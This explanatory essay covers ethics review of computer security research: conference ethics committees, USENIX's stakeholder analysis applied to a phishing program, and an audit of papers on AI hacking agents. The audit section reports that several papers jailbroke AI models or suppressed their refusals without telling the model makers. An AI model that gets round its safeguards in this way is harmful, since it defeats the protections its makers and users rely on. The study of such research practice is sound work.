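Researchers give up some ideas for ethical reasons. One told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that there were "lots of things" the team didn't do because it couldn't find an acceptable method. Another wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but couldn't see how to do so on a university network. A third quickly rejected ideas for deceiving cybercrime offenders.

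Some of these studies might have helped defenders, but the researchers said that they stopped themselves, not that a board stopped them. The attack on the university network would have endangered everyone who relied on the network even if there were no boards. Boards may have some indirect influence, since a researcher who expects a refusal may never apply, and that choice would be easy to mistake for a personal ethical decision.

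The interviews can't show how common this is. The team asked about abandoned ideas only after the first eleven interviews. The participants had also all agreed to talk about ethics, so they may be more cautious than most.

A critic of ethics review might point instead to a shortage of published defence research. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another group of surveys, the ratio averaged about 2.15 to 1 across the 15 for which Zhang could calculate it.

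Zhang offers six explanations for why researchers publish more attacks than defences, and ethics review isn't one of them. Researchers keep getting new AI models to attack, so a novel attack is easier to find than a novel defence. Peer reviewers may accept an attack that works once under favourable conditions, but they expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the system worse. A surprising weakness also makes a clearer paper than a gradual improvement. Defences seem temporary because someone may soon break them, while the discovery of a weakness keeps its prestige. Building a defence can cost far more, especially if it requires new hardware. Companies also often keep their defences secret, so defence work looks scarcer in print than it is.

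These proposed causes are untested. Zhang didn't interview researchers or ask whether an ethics board had slowed them, so the absence of ethics review from these explanations doesn't prove that it has no effect. But Zhang's comparison of publication venues makes ethics review an unlikely explanation for the gap between attack and defence papers. Security conferences and journals accounted for 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, while AI venues accounted for a much more even 332 and 297. Researchers from one university can submit to both kinds of venue and answer to the same board, so the difference between venues probably comes from each field's publishing preferences.

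The count depends heavily on which surveys Zhang chose. Adding up each survey's citations, without removing duplicates, gives 787 to attack papers and 563 to defence papers.

| Surveys included | Attack citations | Defence citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without a survey of attacks made with no view inside the model | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without a survey of mathematical guarantees against attack | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

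Removing a single survey can therefore nearly erase the imbalance or make it much larger. The labels are also debatable. Zhang counted tools for avoiding facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but their users would call them protection. A count of citations also covers only the research that survey authors chose to discuss.

Even a perfect version of this count would provide little evidence about ethics boards. The surveys mostly cover attacks on AI models, such as altering an image so that a model misreads it, or working out whether a person's record was in the training data. Researchers can often do this work with existing datasets and no volunteers. A shortage of studies on how to protect people from AI-written fraud wouldn't show up in these figures.

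Zhang also considers the possibility that the field has enough defences and needs to deploy them. Some defences slow a system down, and others require changes to equipment a company has already bought. To the extent that deployment is the obstacle, as it largely was in the Cairn attacks, a lost study would have done less good than its authors hoped.

Nobody appears to have counted the defence studies that researchers abandoned because of ethics review. Measuring the loss would also require judging what each study could have achieved, since losing one good test of a bank's fraud warnings might matter more than losing ten small surveys. Review boards hold a little of the relevant information. At UCCS, 3% of applications in fiscal 2026 ended in withdrawal, but the university doesn't give the reasons or say whether any concerned security. Ideas that researchers dropped before applying wouldn't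 appear in a board's records.

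## How security conferences judge harm to participants and to the public

The email team's ethics board probably won't consider misuse of the phishing program, so a conference's reviewers may be the first outsiders to ask about it.

Security conferences gradually took on the job of judging harm. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues trace the change through 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviews with 20 researchers, half of whom had held senior reviewing roles. In the 2000s, the committees that chose papers were small enough to meet in one room and discuss every submission. Members raised ethical worries at these meetings, for example about studies of leaked personal data or of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Most of the people these studies put at risk had not volunteered to take part.

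USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its 2013 call for papers, in a single sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) did so in 2017. No call mentioned the Menlo Report until 2022, ten years after its publication.

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up the first conference ethics committees in 2022, partly because of the dispute over "hypocrite commits". One senior interviewee thought the dispute had only sped up a change already under way. Others pointed out that many countries have no ethics boards. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, so the programme chairs, who run the reviewing, can no longer oversee every paper.

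### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

The process usually starts when a reviewer, who reads the paper mainly for its technical merit, flags an ethical problem on the review form. One or two members of the ethics committee then read the paper and question the authors through the submission website. The committee makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. NDSS now has an ethics committee too, while CCS leaves the job to the chairs of its subject tracks.

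Researchers who forgot to warn a company about a flaw can still do so while their paper is under review, but they can't undo the mistreatment of a participant. Most of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought a conference should reject research that relied on unethical methods, even if the results were important.

Conferences have occasionally published a disputed paper with a statement of their concerns on the first page. Some interviewees valued the openness, and others thought it set a bad example. Readers can easily miss the statement because authors often post a copy of the paper online without it.

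The committee sees only what reviewers flag, and reviewers absorbed in the technical details may not flag anything. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. Another had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second accept it. In 2025 USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members, which two interviewees described as effective.

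### What the conferences required in 2026

*Recognition Without Mitigation* compares the 2026 rules. It is by Happe and Cito, who also co-wrote the earlier paper on the ethics of attack agents. The table gives their reading of the four leading conferences' rules. "Conditional" means the conference encouraged the item or required it only in some cases.

| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS |
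|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | No | Conditional | No |
| Harms and benefits | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Possible misuse | Conditional | No | Conditional | No |
| Ethics board review | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
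| Disclosure of flaws to makers | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

All four conferences reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. NDSS was less lenient than the row on misuse suggests, because it also told authors to anticipate and address the negative consequences of publishing their work. The entry for IEEE S&P's ethics section may reflect a recent change, since Hantke and colleagues say only USENIX Security had made such a section mandatory.

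None of the four conferences treated an ethics board's approval as enough to show that a study was ethical. ACM CCS told authors that approval was neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. USENIX explained that ethics boards aren't expected to understand computer security research or know the field's customs.

Authors who submit to several conferences have to keep up with all these rules, and half of the interviewees complained that even a single conference changes its guidelines from year to year. According to Happe and Cito, two smaller conferences, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, offered only a sentence or two of guidance but still reserved the right to reject papers.

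### A stakeholder analysis of the phishing program

USENIX's 2026 rules were the most detailed. Authors had to attach up to a page on ethics. This would normally contain a stakeholder analysis, but they could use another method if they justified it. A stakeholder is anyone the research or its publication might affect. The analysis has four steps, and the email team's phishing program illustrates each one.

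The team first lists the people and organisations the research could affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* separates direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or deal with it closely, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects later. The volunteers are direct stakeholders, and the future recipients of the emails are indirect ones.

Attackers are harder to classify. The guide counts them as indirect stakeholders in its general list, but as direct stakeholders in its example of a tool that finds flaws in the network software of small devices, because an attacker could run the tool on other products. Attackers could reuse the phishing program in the same way. Including attackers among the stakeholders matters more than deciding which kind they are.

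The list of people a study could affect should also include the researchers. For example, if a study uses a language model to write emails, the company that provides the model might close the account of the student who runs the program. USENIX wanted teams to consider such risks and to make sure junior members were free to decide what was right for them.

In the second step, the team works out how the research and its publication could each help or harm everyone on the list. USENIX distinguished tangible harms, such as losing money, from violations of rights, which can occur even if nobody suffers a visible loss. A stranger who pays a fraudster suffers a tangible harm, while an employee who receives a test email without having agreed to take part may suffer only a violation of rights. USENIX's examples of dual use include research into why some people fall for phishing, and the team's response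 records fit that description almost exactly.

The third step covers mitigations (measures that reduce harm), such as restricting access to the program. The team would also have to list the remaining harms, including the chance that a programmer rebuilds the program from the paper.

Finally, the team explains why it decided to do the study and why it decided to publish it. It can weigh harms against benefits, ask whether the study violates anybody's rights, or do both. The two approaches may conflict. For example, a covert test on a company's staff might do more good than harm and still violate the employees' right to refuse. In that case, the team should explain which consideration it put first and why.

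USENIX warned authors against choosing the answer they wanted and then looking for an argument to support it. They should consider how someone outside the project would judge it, and accept that the right decision is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it. Copying an earlier study's procedure isn't a sufficient defence, because the benefits may have shrunk or the harms grown since that study.

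This method does not estimate how many people would use the team's program for fraud, so the team has to make an assumption. USENIX encouraged authors to state and justify such assumptions. Two careful teams could still reach different decisions, but reviewers can challenge a stated assumption they think is wrong.

### When the rules produce paperwork

USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that the rule surprised many authors and led to the rejection of over 20% of submissions in the first of that year's two rounds, mainly because they lacked the section. This figure presumably counts only papers rejected for breaking the submission rules, since leading conferences reject most submissions anyway.

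*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes a message from the programme chairs that supports this reading. Of 2,385 submissions that year, the chairs rejected 350 for breaking submission policies of any kind, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. If those 245 papers were more than 20% of the first round, that round had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second round then had more than 1,160, and the chairs rejected at most about 9% of them, so authors seem to have learned the rule quickly. These numbers are a poor measure of how many studies were unethical, because a harmless paper without the section could be rejected and a harmful one with it could go on to review.

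The argument for requiring everyone to write an ethics section is that the worst ethical problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them think about their research. But a programme chair said almost everyone they had spoken to hated the requirement, mostly because of the strict enforcement. In 2026 a paper could still fail because its ethics appendix had the wrong name.

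One senior researcher compared such rules to complicated password policies, which led people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones. Two junior interviewees admitted taking shortcuts, such as copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. Six interviewees said that some work, such as theoretical cryptography, doesn't need a long discussion of ethics.

These interviews show what can go wrong with a mandatory section, but not how often it does. Eleven of the 20 interviewees worked in the United States, and people who care about ethics may have been more willing to take part.

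USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, though its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 symposium strongly encourages one. The organisers expect established methods to need little ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or serious risks. This should save a lot of pointless writing, but authors who overlook a danger can now leave out the section meant to make them notice it, and reviewers will have to catch the problem without its help.

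### What papers on attack agents report

Happe and Cito also checked what researchers write about ethics when their work is plainly dangerous. They audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. They found 35 of the papers by searching a large publication database in June 2026, and the other 19, all preprints, by following citations to two early papers.

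They scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discussed misuse and whether it gave advice to defenders. They rated most points as covered explicitly, partly or not at all. A bare mention of dual use counted as partial coverage, and a concrete example of misuse counted as explicit. Happe scored all the papers, two AI models scored them again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

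| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to keep the agent from causing harm during the experiment | 49 | 91% |
| Dual use, explicitly or partly | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete measure against misuse by others | 8 | 15% |
| Release of the code | 21 | 39% |
| Release of attack prompts but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or gated for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
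| Nothing about release | 23 | 43% |

A paper counted as taking a concrete measure if it reported at least one of three steps: telling the makers about software flaws or bypassed AI safeguards, withholding the agent or restricting access to it for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. General advice, such as keeping software up to date, didn't count. Including it would have raised the number of qualifying papers from eight to 17.

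Most teams protected their own laboratories, but few described any protection for people whom others might attack with the agent. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, only seven reported a concrete measure. Only two of the 54 papers mentioned that better AI models would make the agent more open to abuse, although Happe and Cito's own agent, cochise, became far more successful with newer models.

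Nine papers used jailbreaks, which are tricks to get past an AI model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that made the model. Three other teams warned AI companies about dangerous abilities they had seen. Researchers seem to treat a jailbreak as a routine step in building an agent, although they would normally report a comparable flaw in ordinary software.

The gap between 57% and 15% partly reflects how the papers were scored. An audit of papers can't detect precautions that teams took but didn't write down, and the teams behind some of the 23 papers that didn't mention release may have kept their code private for safety. Happe and Cito also tried a much more generous count, which treated silence about release as a precaution, accepted general advice, and assumed that anyone who protected a laboratory had understood the risk of misuse. On that count, 52 papers recognised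 the risk and 38 did something about it.

The papers also had few opportunities to be credited with a concrete measure against misuse. Only one reported a new software flaw, so the other 53 had none to disclose. A team could also reasonably decide that its agent adds nothing to tools already in circulation, publish it openly, and be recorded as having no concrete measure. The audit shows that most teams didn't explain how they had limited misuse, but it doesn't show that they were reckless. The 27 papers that released code or prompts mentioned dual use more often than the other 27 (70% versus 44%), though with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

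Happe and Cito report that the two early papers, one of which is their own, both suppressed a model's refusals.

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. They want conferences to ask which steps prevent misuse and what harm the authors are prepared to accept. Asking this seems right for papers on attack agents, but for a paper on faster encryption, for example, it would mostly produce more of the boilerplate that authors already copy from one another.

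### Too late for participants, sometimes in time for the public

A more basic weakness of conference review is that it happens after the study. If the email team had tricked people who never agreed to take part, rejecting the paper would not have helped those people. Rejection might discourage other teams from doing the same, though researchers can often publish a rejected paper elsewhere.

Peer review can still help prevent misuse if the attack program hasn't been released. Reviewers can persuade the authors to restrict access to it or to warn filter makers first. But USENIX lets authors post a preprint, give talks and disclose flaws publicly while their paper is under review, so an attack tool may be online before any reviewer opens the paper. A simple improvement would be to ask authors to hold back potentially dangerous code until the acceptance decision, even if they publish the paper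 itself.

An alternative is to give ethics advice earlier, but this has been hard to do. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that answered authors' questions about ethics. It closed because few people used it and those who most needed advice might not have thought to ask. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees about their ideas beforehand, but at least four senior interviewees said the committees didn't have enough people.

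### Proposals for earlier or shared review

In 2024 Dirksen and colleagues proposed federated review boards, through which institutions would share the work of reviewing studies before they start. Medicine already has a similar arrangement, as the Common Rule requires most US institutions that collaborate on a federally funded study to rely on a single board. Hantke and colleagues mention no trial of federated boards in security research.

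A shared board could help researchers who have no board of their own, or whose board mostly reviews medical trials, because several institutions together could recruit members who understand computer security. But it would add to their work if each university also insisted on its own review. A shared board working under the Common Rule would also still have a reason to set aside what criminals might do with the results, unless the institutions asked it to consider misuse.

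The conferences could also share a committee. Interviewees gave this idea an average of 4 out of 5, but they had been told to ignore practical difficulties, and several raised them anyway. The conferences have different managers and tight timetables, and already struggle to find reviewers. Some interviewees preferred a joint body that would write common rules and leave each conference to decide its own cases. This hasn't been tried, but Hantke and colleagues have opened a public wiki where people can discuss such rules. Common rules would save authors from rewriting their ethics section for every conference, and writing the rules would take far fewer people than running a joint committee.

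Another proposal is for researchers to register each study by depositing a dated plan before it begins, as medical researchers and social scientists already do. This would take a security team some time, though an ethics application or grant proposal may already contain most of the plan. But registration protects people only if someone reads the plan and can ask for changes, which requires the same scarce reviewers. A public register might also warn the people researchers plan to observe, or give attackers ideas, so plans for attack research would have to stay private at first.

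Self-assessment questions would take less work. In 2023 Reidsma and colleagues drew up a set of questions about disclosing software flaws that ethics boards could add to their own forms. Researchers could answer them quickly, and a board without a security expert would know what to ask. Hantke and colleagues don't say whether any board has adopted the questions. Applicants for EU research money already assess their own projects for possible misuse. But a team that never applies to an ethics board, because its work involves no human subjects, wouldn't see the questions.

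Universities could reach such a team by reviewing a project's effects on society. Stanford University began trying this in 2020. Researchers couldn't receive money from participating grant programmes until they had described their project's risks to society and agreed with a panel of academics on how to reduce them. According to the organisers, everyone who responded to a survey after the first year was willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small and the organisers ran it themselves, but the result suggests researchers don't always resent this kind of review.

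Panel review adds to researchers' burden, especially for those who build attack tools without volunteers and currently need no approval. It could also lead to the censorship that critics of ethics boards have long feared. A sensible compromise would be to ask every applicant a few questions and send the panel only the projects that could produce attack material.

The email team would have benefited mainly from the timing of a panel's review. Before anyone had written the phishing program, the panel could have suggested building it to imitate only one invented company, as the Sandia group did with its emails. The program might have been nearly as useful for training filters, and a fraudster would have had to alter it before using it on a real firm. A conference reviewer sees the program only after it is finished, and can then do little more than ask the team to keep it private.
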